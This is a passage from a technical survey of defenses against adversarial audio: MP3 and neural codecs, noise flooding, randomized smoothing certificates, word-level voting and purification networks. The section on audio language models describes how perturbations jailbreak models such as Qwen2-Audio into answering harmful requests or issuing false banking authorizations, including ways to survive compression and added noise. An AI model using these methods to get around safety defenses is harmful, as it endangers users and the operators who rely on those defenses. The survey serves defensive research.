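| Median smoothing | 3.6% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 73.6% |
| Downsampling | 11.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 69.6% |
| Rounding to 256 | 3.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
| Rounding to 1,024 | 30.7% | 36.6% | 62.4% | 70.0% |

On LibriSpeech, rounding samples to multiples of 256 removed most of the damage from the attack and barely affected clean audio, although the WER was still 29 percent. On Common Voice, where DeepSpeech made many mistakes even without an attack, no transformation brought the WER below 68 percent. With a step of 1,024, rounding itself caused most of the errors, because speech is redundant enough to survive mild transformations but not stronger ones.

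*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) tested low-pass filtering and mu-law compression against an attack on the smallest English version of Whisper. The attack puts a fixed 0.64-second noise before a recording, which usually makes Whisper produce an empty transcript. The low-pass filter weakened the attack most when its cutoff was between 6,500 and 7,000 Hz, high enough to leave most speech sounds intact. Mu-law compression, a telephone method that represents loud samples more coarsely than quiet ones, had no effect. Wong and Shen did not optimize the noise against the filter, so they did not test whether an attacker could evade it by moving the noise to lower frequencies.

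### Adaptive attacks on rounding, smoothing and downsampling

Yang and colleagues also attacked each transformation adaptively. Downsampling and averaging are differentiable, so they could backpropagate through both. For the median, they passed the gradient to whichever sample had supplied the median value. For rounding, they changed samples only by whole multiples of 256, because adding 256 to a sample always raises its rounded value by exactly 256. They again used 50 clips from each dataset:

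| Transformation | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Relative loudness, LibriSpeech | Relative loudness, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (oblivious attack) | n/a | n/a | −36.1 dB | −35.7 dB |
| Downsampling | 92% | 90% | −21.4 dB | −20.9 dB |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | −23.6 dB | −23.4 dB |
| Rounding to 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.0 dB | −9.5 dB |

With 50 clips, the difference between 92 and 98 percent is only three clips. An attacker who knows the transformation can nearly always get past it and fool DeepSpeech, but only with a larger perturbation. Perturbations that survived downsampling had peaks more than five times as high as those of the oblivious attack, and those that survived median smoothing had peaks about four times as high. Averaging required the smallest increase, to about −25 dB, or three times the oblivious attack's peak.

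Yang and colleagues consider the extra noise tolerable to listeners because most of it falls between −15 and −45 dB, a range they take from Carlini and Wagner. But Carlini and Wagner used that range only to describe how loud their perturbations were, and they ran no listening test. When Qin and colleagues ran one, 66 percent of listeners heard noise in ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples. Perturbations with peaks four or five times as high should be easier to hear. The rounding attack is louder than anything in that range, with peaks about a third as high as the recording's. People might still understand the words and suspect nothing, but nobody tested that either.

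The rounding attack was also louder than it had to be. Raising a sample from 120 to 129 changes its rounded value from 0 to 256, but Yang and colleagues' attack had to add the full 256. If sample values are spread evenly, moving a rounded value up by one step takes an average change of 128, half of what their attack used. The saving never exceeds one step per sample, so it is proportionally smaller for bigger moves. In a clip that peaks at 12,400, a perturbation at −10 dB reaches about 15 steps, so removing the surplus from each sample would barely change the peak. The restriction to full steps may have added more loudness by keeping the attack from favoring samples that were already close to a rounding boundary. The −10 dB figure is therefore an upper limit on how loud rounding forces a perturbation to be, and the loudness actually needed could be much lower.

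Oblivious tests remain common, and they can mislead about which transformation is best. In *IO-RAE*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) protect privacy by replacing sensitive words with adversarial noise that makes a recognizer write something else and that an authorized listener can later remove. They tested 200 clips from each of three datasets on a later version of DeepSpeech, then applied seven transformations that the attack had not taken into account: average and median smoothing, a low-pass filter, quantization, added noise, MP3 and Opus. Without a transformation, the recognizer wrote the chosen false words in 95 to 96.5 percent of cases. The transformations lowered that to between 4.5 and 68.5 percent, depending on the method and dataset. Average smoothing was the most effective, leaving at most 10.5 percent, although it was the easiest to overcome in Yang and colleagues' adaptive tests.

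None of the seven transformations recovered the real words, which the recognizer still got wrong in at least 98.5 percent of cases. This is weak evidence about small perturbations, because these were very loud, with average SNRs from about 3 dB down to −12 dB. At −12 dB, the noise has about 16 times the energy of the recording. Zhu and colleagues also turned down the volume of the sensitive words before adding the noise, and no transformation can restore speech that is missing from the recording.

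### MP3 as a defense for speech recognizers

MP3 seemed especially promising because it discards sounds that people cannot hear, and attackers try to make their perturbations inaudible. Schönherr and colleagues tested it on the hidden perturbations they had created to attack the Kaldi speech recognizer. Compression garbled the attacker's target transcription but did not restore the original one. They expected that training a recognizer on MP3 audio would only push the perturbations into the audible range.

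Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) reported a clearer success in *ADAGIO*, an interactive tool for trying attacks and defenses on DeepSpeech. They made 500 adversarial clips with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 92.45 percent produced the exact target transcription. None did after MP3 or AMR compression, but DeepSpeech did not fully recover the original words. The WER on the adversarial clips was 78 percent after MP3 and 67 percent after AMR, compared with 37 percent for clean, uncompressed audio. Compression also raised the WER on clean audio, to 40 percent with MP3 and 49 percent with AMR.

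Das and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because, they wrote, these were far too slow and often failed to converge. But Carlini and Wagner had already reported adversarial examples that survive MP3 compression, in the same paper that introduced the attack Das and colleagues used. Those examples needed about 15 dB more distortion, similar to the increase needed to survive downsampling. Carlini and Wagner mention the result only briefly, without a bitrate or success rate, so it shows that such perturbations exist but gives only a rough idea of how much distortion they require.

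In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested a newer type of recognizer that combines CTC with a text-generating decoder. They computed untargeted perturbations on the recognizer's spectral features with a single gradient step, then converted the result back to audio. For the model trained on uncompressed speech, the character error rate was 17.8 percent on clean audio and 70.5 percent on the adversarial features. Converting those features to audio lowered the adversarial error rate to 62.2 percent, and MP3 compression at 24 kbps lowered it to 57.4 percent. Compression therefore accounts for less than 5 points of the 13-point improvement.

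In the same experiments, MP3 compression raised the CER for speech with very faint, low-pitched noise from 17.9 percent, practically the same as for clean speech, to 25.3 percent. Compression therefore harmed nearly clean speech more than it helped attacked speech. Andronic and colleagues point out that MP3 reduces errors from adversarial noise but increases errors from ordinary noise, which suggests that it disrupts something specific to the attack. However, most of their adversarial clips had more noise energy than speech energy, so the perturbations were not the faint ones that MP3 should be best at removing.

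*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) uses adversarial audio to stop bots from transcribing the spoken puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, so the bot's operator is the one who wants to remove the perturbation. MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus all failed to remove it, though MP3 gave the lowest WER of the four.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec learns to compress audio. An encoder network turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, the codec rounds each vector to one that can be stored as a few numbers, and a decoder network turns the rounded vectors back into sound. Most neural codecs do the rounding with residual vector quantization, which uses several codebooks, or fixed lists of vectors. The codec picks the entry in the first codebook nearest to the vector, subtracts it, picks the entry in the second codebook nearest to the remainder, and so on. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen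 entries.

A codec that quantizes a single number instead of a vector might have one codebook containing 0, 5 and 10 and another containing −2, 0 and 2. For an encoder output of 7.3, it picks 5, then 2 for the remaining 2.3, and stores 7. A perturbation that raises the output to 7.4 doesn't change the stored value. But if the output rises to 7.6, the codec picks 10, then −2 for the remaining −2.4, and stores 8. Adding codebooks brings the stored value closer to the encoder output, which preserves more of the speech but also more of the perturbation.

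Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three neural audio codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They placed the codecs in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 and varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. All attacks were untargeted and took 100 steps. They scaled each recording to a peak of 1, so a limit of 0.001 on the perturbation corresponds to a relative loudness of −60 dB, and a limit of 0.01 to −40 dB.

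The oblivious test ran PGD against the recognizer without accounting for the codec. The first adaptive test combined BPDA, which treated the codec as the identity function in the backward pass, with EOT, which averaged over eight slightly noisy copies. The table gives the WER for both attacks, with the codecs at 4.4 to 4.5 kbps and MP3 at its minimum of 8 kbps. The row without a defense shows ordinary PGD at both limits.

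| Defense | Whisper, oblivious, −60 dB | Whisper, adaptive, −40 dB | wav2vec 2.0, oblivious, −60 dB | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive, −40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 82.1% | 10.1% | 23.2% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 104.7% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 32.6% | 16.7% | 29.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 11.2% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 8.7% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |

The neural codecs brought the WER under the oblivious attack close to its clean values of 5.3 percent for Whisper and 3.9 percent for wav2vec 2.0. A moderate number of codebooks often worked best, since too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than with no defense.

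The adaptive attack broke MP3, behind which both recognizers made at least as many errors as with no defense at the same loudness limit. The neural codecs seemed to hold up, but the Whisper results look suspicious. Behind DAC, the adaptive attack caused fewer errors than the oblivious one, even though it could change each sample ten times as much. At −46 dB, the adaptive attack produced a WER of only about 7 percent behind each of the three codecs, again less than the oblivious attack at −60 dB. The adaptive tests used half as many clips, but an attack designed around the defense and given a looser limit should not do worse. Prescott and colleagues also found that the adaptive attack's loss hardly improved during the search, which suggests a poor gradient.

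They therefore replaced the identity function with a smooth version of the codebook lookup. Instead of picking the nearest entry, it mixes all entries $e_j$ according to their distance from the input $r$:

$$\tilde Q(r)=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(-\lVert r-e_k\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ gives the nearest entry more weight in the mixture. In the example, an input of 7.4 is slightly closer to 5 than to 10. With $\tau=1$, the mixture is about 6.3 and rises smoothly with the input, so the attacker can follow the gradient toward the next entry. With $\tau=0.1$, the mixture is almost exactly 5. Prescott and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 during the attack and tested the finished audio on the real codec.

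This attack generally caused the most errors of the three, with the largest increases when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. The advantage of a moderate number largely disappeared, and for most combinations of codec and recognizer, except DAC with Whisper, the WER now stayed level or fell as the number of codebooks increased. The codecs had therefore seemed robust partly because of a weak attack. It is uncertain how much protection is left, because Prescott and colleagues did not tune the temperature schedule to each codec. They also did not try targeted attacks.

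### Targeted attacks that pass through codecs

Recent work on codecs often concerns audio language models, which take speech as input and generate a reply instead of a transcript. Some attacks on these models survive compression without being designed to. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports an attack that makes them answer harmful requests. On 23 requests, it succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal 69.6 percent of the time, both before and after MP3 compression at 128 kbps. It was less effective against two Qwen models after MP3 compression, but still worked in 65 to 70 percent of cases after AAC compression. Compression weakens other attacks more. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) reports that it weakened a denial-of-service attack on speech language models, but that an adaptive attacker could take compression into account. An attack on Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can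 Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) failed almost completely after EnCodec compression.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) carried out an adaptive attack in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*. Instead of changing the audio samples directly, they encode a recording with EnCodec, change the encoder's output before any rounding, and decode it back to sound. After a warm-up without compression, they pass the sound through Opus at a random bitrate on every other optimization step, using a straight-through gradient. EnCodec's decoder produces almost nothing above 4,000 Hz, so the perturbation is mainly in the low frequencies that codecs preserve best.

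In Roh and colleagues' tests on 50 spoken banking requests, the attack made Qwen2-Audio produce an exact target output, such as a false authorization, in 88 percent of cases both without compression and after Opus compression at 128 kbps, so Opus at that bitrate gave no protection. At 64 kbps, the attack still succeeded in 80 percent of cases. The perturbations also worked after MP3 compression, which the attack had not been optimized for, with success rates of 74 to 90 percent at 64 kbps and above. An attack that changed the waveform directly, with the same training and SNR, never exceeded 26 percent. Roh and colleagues conclude that direct changes to the waveform are poorly suited to surviving codecs. Their setup may also have put the direct attack at a disadvantage, since Carlini and Wagner made direct changes that survived MP3 in 2018.

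Stronger compression still helped. Opus at 16 kbps cut the success rate on Qwen2-Audio to 10 percent. The attack had not been optimized against AAC. For the same banking requests, AAC at 64 kbps and above cut the success rate to 2 percent or less on two of the three models, but only to between 54 and 66 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni. The perturbations were also loud, with an SNR of about 5.8 dB, which means the recording had less than four times the energy of the perturbation.

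## Added noise and randomized smoothing

Compression and filtering try to remove the perturbation. Other defenses leave it in place and add random noise on top, in one of three ways:

- Noise flooding measures how much noise it takes to change the recognizer's output. A clip whose output changes too easily counts as adversarial.
- Noise preprocessing adds one random signal to every recording before recognition.
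- Randomized smoothing runs the recognizer on many noisy copies of a recording and combines the outputs by a vote.

All three are based on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so that random noise changes an adversarial output more than a correct one. Noise preprocessing and smoothing also work only if the recognizer stays accurate under enough noise to stop an attack. For smoothing, a mathematical proof can replace the assumption of fragility. If the vote among the noisy copies is clear enough, no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, whatever the attacker knows.

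### Noise flooding

*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) presents a detector for spoken-command classifiers. The detector classifies a clip, adds a random integer between −50 and 50 to every sample, and classifies the clip again. If the label is the same, it draws new noise between −100 and 100, then between −150 and 150, and so on until the label changes or the noise reaches a maximum. The noise level at which the label changes is the flooding score, and a clip that scores below a threshold is classed as adversarial.

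Most of the information in speech lies at low frequencies, while adversarial noise is not confined to any band. Rajaratnam and Kalita therefore also computed scores with the added noise restricted to one of four bands, each 2,000 Hz wide. They tested the detector on 900 ordinary clips and 856 adversarial clips from the genetic attack that had fooled a Speech Commands model. With noise at all frequencies, the detector caught 93.1 percent of the adversarial clips, and 89.8 percent of the clips it flagged were adversarial. It caught slightly more with noise in the lowest band and performed worst with noise in the highest band. A classifier trained on all five scores caught 93.5 percent with a precision of 91.8 percent, which implies that it flagged about 8 percent of the ordinary clips, far too many for a system that is rarely attacked.

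Rajaratnam and Kalita tested only the unmodified genetic attack and warned that the detector might not withstand more complex attacks. An adaptive attacker could keep optimizing after the label first changes, until the new label withstands as much noise as an ordinary clip's label. Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant examples for DeepSpeech show that such perturbations are possible, but it is unknown how loud they would have to be to fool the flooding detector.

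### The certified radius

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which outputs the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the recording $x$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\epsilon)=k\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian, with an independent value of standard deviation $\sigma$ for every audio sample. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the output of $g$ then stays the same for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R$, where

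$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

is the certified radius. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point, in standard deviations, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and 2.33 for 99 percent.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud of points centered on $x$. Adding $\delta$ moves the center of the cloud to $x+\delta$. The winning label loses the most votes if $f$ gives it exactly to those copies whose position along the direction of $\delta$ is below some cutoff, because the whole cloud then moves straight toward the cutoff. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement loses more. Along any one direction, Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the cutoff must lie at $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for a share $p$ of the copies to fall below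 it. After the cloud has moved by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the remaining share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This exceeds $1/2$ when the expression in parentheses is positive, i.e. when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument requires no assumptions about the network or the attack.

Take a one-second clip with 16,000 samples, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Let its root mean square (RMS), a measure of average level, be 0.1. The length of the clip as a vector is then $0.1\times\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx 12.6$. With $\sigma=0.02$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is $0.02\times 2.33\approx 0.047$, and a perturbation of that size has an SNR of

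$$20\log_{10}\frac{12.6}{0.047}\approx 49\text{ dB}$$

The certificate covers only perturbations at least this quiet. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) cites SNRs of 30 to 40 dB for targeted attacks on an undefended DeepSpeech2, a recognizer trained with the CTC loss. Those perturbations have roughly three to nine times the amplitude that the certificate allows, so it does not rule out such attacks.

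The noise in this example, at an SNR of 14 dB, is much louder than the perturbations it protects against. Random noise spreads its energy over all 16,000 dimensions of the clip, and only its strength in the single direction of the perturbation counts toward the certificate. To certify the same clip against perturbations at 30 dB, the defender would need noise with about three times the energy of the speech, and the classifier would still have to give 99 percent of the noisy copies the same label. Longer clips make the problem worse, because the radius depends only on $\sigma$ and $p$ while the energy of the speech grows with its duration. For a ten-second clip, the same radius corresponds to 59 dB.

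The defender also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. The limit is 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 4.3σ with a million. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

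### Certificates for commands and voices

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a small network on Speech Commands and on ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds. They used 10,000 noisy copies per clip and four noise levels between $\sigma=0.0025$ and $\sigma=0.02$. On Speech Commands, the smoothed classifier classified about 92 percent of clips correctly with a certified radius above zero at every noise level. The median radius was 3.2σ, the largest provable with 10,000 copies.

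These high percentages come with very small radii. At the highest noise level, the median certificate covered only perturbations with an SNR of at least 66 dB on Speech Commands and 73 dB on ESC-50. The certificates are weaker than in the worked example because the clips were louder. The reported radii and SNRs imply an RMS of 1, which makes noise with $\sigma=0.02$ 20 dB fainter relative to the recording than it was in that example. The two datasets differ because the ESC-50 clips are longer, at five seconds. Accuracy on Speech Commands hardly fell as the noise increased, so the classifier could probably have tolerated more noise, which would have allowed larger certificates.

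A radius on its own is therefore hard to interpret, and Park and colleagues ask researchers to report the SNR as well. They also found that ordinary processing steps change what a certificate means:

- If the defender adds the noise to log-mel features instead of the waveform, the proof covers changes to those features. There is no direct way to convert that radius into a limit on changes to the audio. On ESC-50, smoothing the features certified 68.4 percent of clips and smoothing the waveform 65.5 percent, but the two percentages describe different guarantees.
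- If the program clips noisy samples to the range from −1 to 1, the proof still holds, but only for the classifier together with the clipping. In these tests, clipping changed the audio about 270 times as much as the noise did on Speech Commands, and certified accuracy fell from 92 to 80 percent.

Other researchers have extended certificates to new tasks or tried to enlarge them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, obtained better certificates for spoken commands by cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certified systems that identify which enrolled person is speaking. Such a system turns a recording into a vector that describes the voice and picks the enrolled person with the nearest vector. Korzh and colleagues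 average the vectors of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. They derive the radius from how much closer the average is to the nearest enrolled person than to the second nearest.

In the main tests, with $\sigma=0.01$ and three-second clips, the radii were only a few thousandths. For a clip with an RMS of 0.1, a radius of 0.003 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 77 dB. Computing one certificate could require up to 100,000 noisy copies and took about 30 seconds with one model and two minutes with the other. The method does not apply to speaker verification, because a verifier compares the recording with one claimed identity and has no second-nearest person. Each certificate covers only the tested recording, so a new recording of the same speaker needs its own.

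### Why majority voting fails on sentences

A command classifier chooses from a short list, so its outputs for thousands of noisy copies can easily agree. Voting on transcripts is harder because a transcript can be almost any text, and small errors split the vote. If a recognizer gets each word of a 20-word sentence right in 80 percent of noisy copies, and the errors are independent, only about 1 percent of the copies give the whole sentence correctly. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of an utterance typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript got more than one vote.

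*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) tests noise without the vote, transcribing a single noisy copy. Against a targeted attack on DeepSpeech2, the noise raised the WER measured against the attacker's sentence from 5 percent to between 80 and 86 percent, so the attacker mostly failed. On Espresso, a newer transformer-based recognizer, it rose only from 4 percent to between 12 and 26 percent. The WER measured against the speaker's actual words stayed at 100 percent on both, so the noise recovered none of the original speech, even though, as Olivier and Raj point out, the attacks were not adaptive.

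### Voting word by word

Olivier and Raj replaced the vote on whole sentences with ROVER, a method that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the transcripts of different recognizers. ROVER aligns the transcripts word by word, using when each word occurs, and picks the most common word at each position. It combines "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "learn off the light" into "turn off the light", although none of the three is correct. In the 20-word example, each word would be right in about 13 of the 16 copies, so voting word by word would usually recover the sentence.

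Voting cannot help if most copies get the same word wrong, so the recognizer also has to handle noise. Olivier and Raj tried two remedies. They fine-tuned DeepSpeech2 for one pass through the training data with Gaussian noise added. Alternatively, they left the recognizer unchanged and used speech enhancement, here an older signal-processing filter that estimates the noise and reduces it. Without any noise, DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 9.7 percent on LibriSpeech test-clean, and their Espresso transformer had 5.7 percent. The table shows the WER on ordinary speech after they added noise:

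| Recognizer and defense | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, one noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2, majority vote over 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| DeepSpeech2, ROVER over 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSpeech2 with enhancement, one copy | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSpeech2 with enhancement, ROVER | 14% | 26% |
| DeepSpeech2 with fine-tuning, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech2 with fine-tuning, ROVER | 9% | 12% |
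| Transformer, one noisy copy | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer with enhancement, ROVER | 8.1% | 15% |

The noise made the unmodified recognizers much less accurate. Even the lower level nearly tripled DeepSpeech2's WER. Fine-tuning removed most of the added errors, and ROVER removed some of the rest. With both, DeepSpeech2 made no more errors at the lower noise level than it had without noise. Olivier and Raj limited the vote to 16 copies because ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts.

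### Adaptive attacks on the word vote

Olivier and Raj attacked DeepSpeech2 with knowledge of the defense. They used straight-through gradients for the enhancement filter and averaged each gradient over 16 noise draws (EOT). The averaging made a difference. In one test of untargeted PGD at an SNR of 35 dB, it raised the WER from 29 to 34 percent. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had no distortion limit, and measured how loud the perturbation had to be. All figures are for 100 clips:

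| Defense | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 35 dB | WER, PGD at 25 dB | SNR of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuning and ROVER, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
| Fine-tuning and ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |
| Enhancement and ROVER, σ = 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 60% | 10 dB |
| Enhancement and ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 56% | 5 dB |

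The targeted attack got past every defense, with transcripts that differed from the attacker's sentence by at most 8 percent of the words. But against fine-tuning and noise at $\sigma=0.02$, it needed a perturbation with about nine times the amplitude, which lowered the SNR from 27 to 8 dB. At 8 dB the speech has only about six times the energy of the perturbation, and Olivier and Raj describe the result as very audible.

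The defense did less against untargeted attacks. PGD at an SNR of 25 dB made about 60 percent of the words wrong, and even at 35 dB it raised the WER to more than 30 percent. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard for people to perceive at an SNR above 20 to 25 dB, yet they call their strongest defense robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. The damage was far worse without the defense, but a quiet perturbation can still garble a transcript when the attacker doesn't need a specific output.

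ROVER added almost no robustness. Under attack, the fine-tuned recognizer did about as well with one noisy copy as with 16, and the targeted attack needed the same SNRs of 14 and 8 dB in both cases. ROVER's vote did reduce errors on ordinary speech. Much of the protection came from fine-tuning. Even without noise at recognition time, the recognizer fine-tuned at $\sigma=0.02$ forced the targeted attack down to an SNR of 15 dB, although it did worse against PGD.

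A stronger attack might need less distortion than the table shows, because PGD ran for only 50 steps and the straight-through gradient may poorly approximate the enhancement filter's gradient.

### A certificate for word error rate

Olivier and Raj also proved a robustness guarantee that doesn't require a majority of the noisy copies to produce the same transcript. The defender fixes a sentence $s$, such as the output of ROVER, and a tolerance $k$, then checks whether each noisy copy's transcript has a WER below $k$ measured against $s$. This is a yes-or-no classification, so the earlier proof applies. If the answer is yes for a share $p$ of the copies, it remains yes for more than half of them under any perturbation smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

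The guarantee is loose, because a tolerance of 20 percent still allows one word in a ten-word command to change, which can reverse its meaning. The sentence $s$ may also be wrong, since the proof compares transcripts with the recognizer's own output and not with what the speaker said. Olivier and Raj did not compute any certificates, because each would have taken tens of thousands of passes through the recognizer. When Park and colleagues reviewed certified defenses for audio in 2026, Olivier and Raj's work was still the only work on speech recognition they listed.

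### Noise as a defense of spoken-language models

Since 2024, researchers have also tested added noise as a defense for audio language models (also called spoken-language models). Attackers usually try to jailbreak these models, making them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) trained four such models and attacked them with targeted PGD on recordings of harmful questions. The attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time or more, with perturbations at an average SNR of at least 60 dB.

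Their defense, which they call time-domain noise flooding, adds a single draw of white noise. Unlike Rajaratnam and Kalita's detector, it does not measure a flooding score. Against the oblivious attack, even noise at 60 dB cut the success rate to between 3 and 8 percent, and noise at 30 dB cut it to at most 2.2 percent. These results support the premise that the perturbations are fragile, since noise about as faint as the perturbation was enough to disrupt it.

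At 30 dB, the noise also lowered the share of harmless questions that the models answered helpfully, by 8 to 12 percentage points. Noise can even cause the harmful answers it is meant to prevent. Peri and colleagues also tested SpeechGPT, a public model. With random noise alone, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of three tries to about a fifth of the questions it had handled safely.

Peri and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on one model with noise at 24 dB. It succeeded 68.2 percent of the time with perturbations averaging 10 dB, compared with 90.9 percent at 60 dB without the defense. The defense made this attack harder, but the difference in amplitude, a factor of about 300, does not reliably show how much distortion a good adaptive attack would need. The attack did not search for the quietest perturbation that worked. Peri and colleagues made its steps ten times larger, which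 by itself can make the perturbation up to 20 dB louder, and they report no averaging over noise draws. The attack had no distortion limit, so a success rate of 68 percent means that it was too weak or stopped too early. They acknowledge that allowing more than 100 steps could raise the success rate.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested white noise at three levels on Qwen2-Audio. The noise raised the share of adversarial clips that produced no harmful answer from 20.5 percent to between 96 and 99 percent. It also raised the model's word error rate on LibriSpeech test-clean from 2.6 percent to 7 percent at the lowest level and 28 percent at the highest. Part of the apparent safety may come from this loss of accuracy, because the scoring looked for set phrases and could count a meaningless answer as safe.

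Djanibekov and colleagues propose a less damaging alternative to added noise. They find the neurons that react most to adversarial noise and replace their activations with those from a denoised version of the recording. With 5 percent of the neurons in the language model replaced, 96 percent of the adversarial clips produced no harmful answer, and the WER was only 3.2 percent. For the safety test, however, they took the replacement activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. They also reused adversarial clips made for the undefended model, so they did not test either the noise or the alternative against an adaptive attack. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tests white noise, MP3 and AAC against a different jailbreak attack and concludes that audio models need more effective defenses.

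## Learned models that clean the audio before recognition

Random noise disrupts adversarial perturbations but also makes speech harder to recognize. A neural network trained on clean speech might repair that damage and remove the perturbation at the same time. Researchers call this approach purification. It assumes that natural speech makes up a tiny part of all possible waveforms, and that an attacked recording lies just outside that part, closer to what the speaker said than to any other speech. If so, a model that moves every input to the nearest natural speech would restore the original words, regardless of the attack.

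However, the purifier is also a neural network, and an attacker who knows how it works can search for perturbations that make it produce the wrong speech. Purification stops adaptive attacks only if such perturbations don't exist or have to be loud.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder uses an encoder network to compress its input into a short vector and a decoder network to rebuild the input from it. If the autoencoder is trained only on clean speech, the vector should retain the speech but not the perturbation. Yang and colleagues adapted this idea from MagNet, a defense against adversarial images. They processed the audio frame by frame, because passing whole recordings through the autoencoder did not work.

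The autoencoder did more harm than good. On ordinary Common Voice clips, it raised DeepSpeech's word error rate (WER) from 27.5 to 57.6 percent. On clips attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method, the WER with the autoencoder was 76.5 percent, higher than with smoothing, downsampling or rounding. On LibriSpeech, the WER with the autoencoder was 30 percent for ordinary clips and 99.4 percent for attacked ones.

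On spoken commands, the autoencoder cut the success rate of the genetic attack from 84 to 8.2 percent. But Yang and colleagues point out that a defense could cut it to about 10 percent by destroying the audio, because the classifier would then be guessing among ten labels. They ran no adaptive attack because the autoencoder had already failed against oblivious ones. The poor results may be due more to this early model than to autoencoders in general, since modern neural codecs have a similar design and preserve speech much better.

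### Enhancement networks and GANs

A speech enhancement network learns to turn noisy recordings into clean ones by training on pairs of the two. Wu and colleagues tested one such network, Conv-TasNet, as a defense for a classifier of the spoken digits zero to nine. They trained it on a fixed set of adversarial clips, then ran untargeted PGD against the network and the classifier together. The attack could change each sample by at most 0.002, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1.

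With the network in place, the classifier got 98 percent of ordinary clips right. Its accuracy under attack was 13 percent after 10 attack steps and 1 percent after 70, the same as with no defense. Wu and colleagues then continued training the network on new adversarial clips computed against the whole system, a method Joshi and colleagues had proposed in 2022. This raised accuracy after 70 attack steps to 41 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary clips to 90 percent. The improvement came from training on attacks, so it does little to support the premise that knowledge of clean speech is enough.

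A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random numbers into realistic samples. DefenseGAN, originally an image defense, searches for the random numbers that make the generator's output most similar to the input, and gives the classifier that output instead, so the classifier never receives the attacker's input. When Wu and colleagues tried this with WaveGAN, an audio generator, the classifier got only 8 percent of ordinary clips right, slightly worse than guessing, because WaveGAN could not reproduce the particular recordings it had to purify.

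### How AudioPure works

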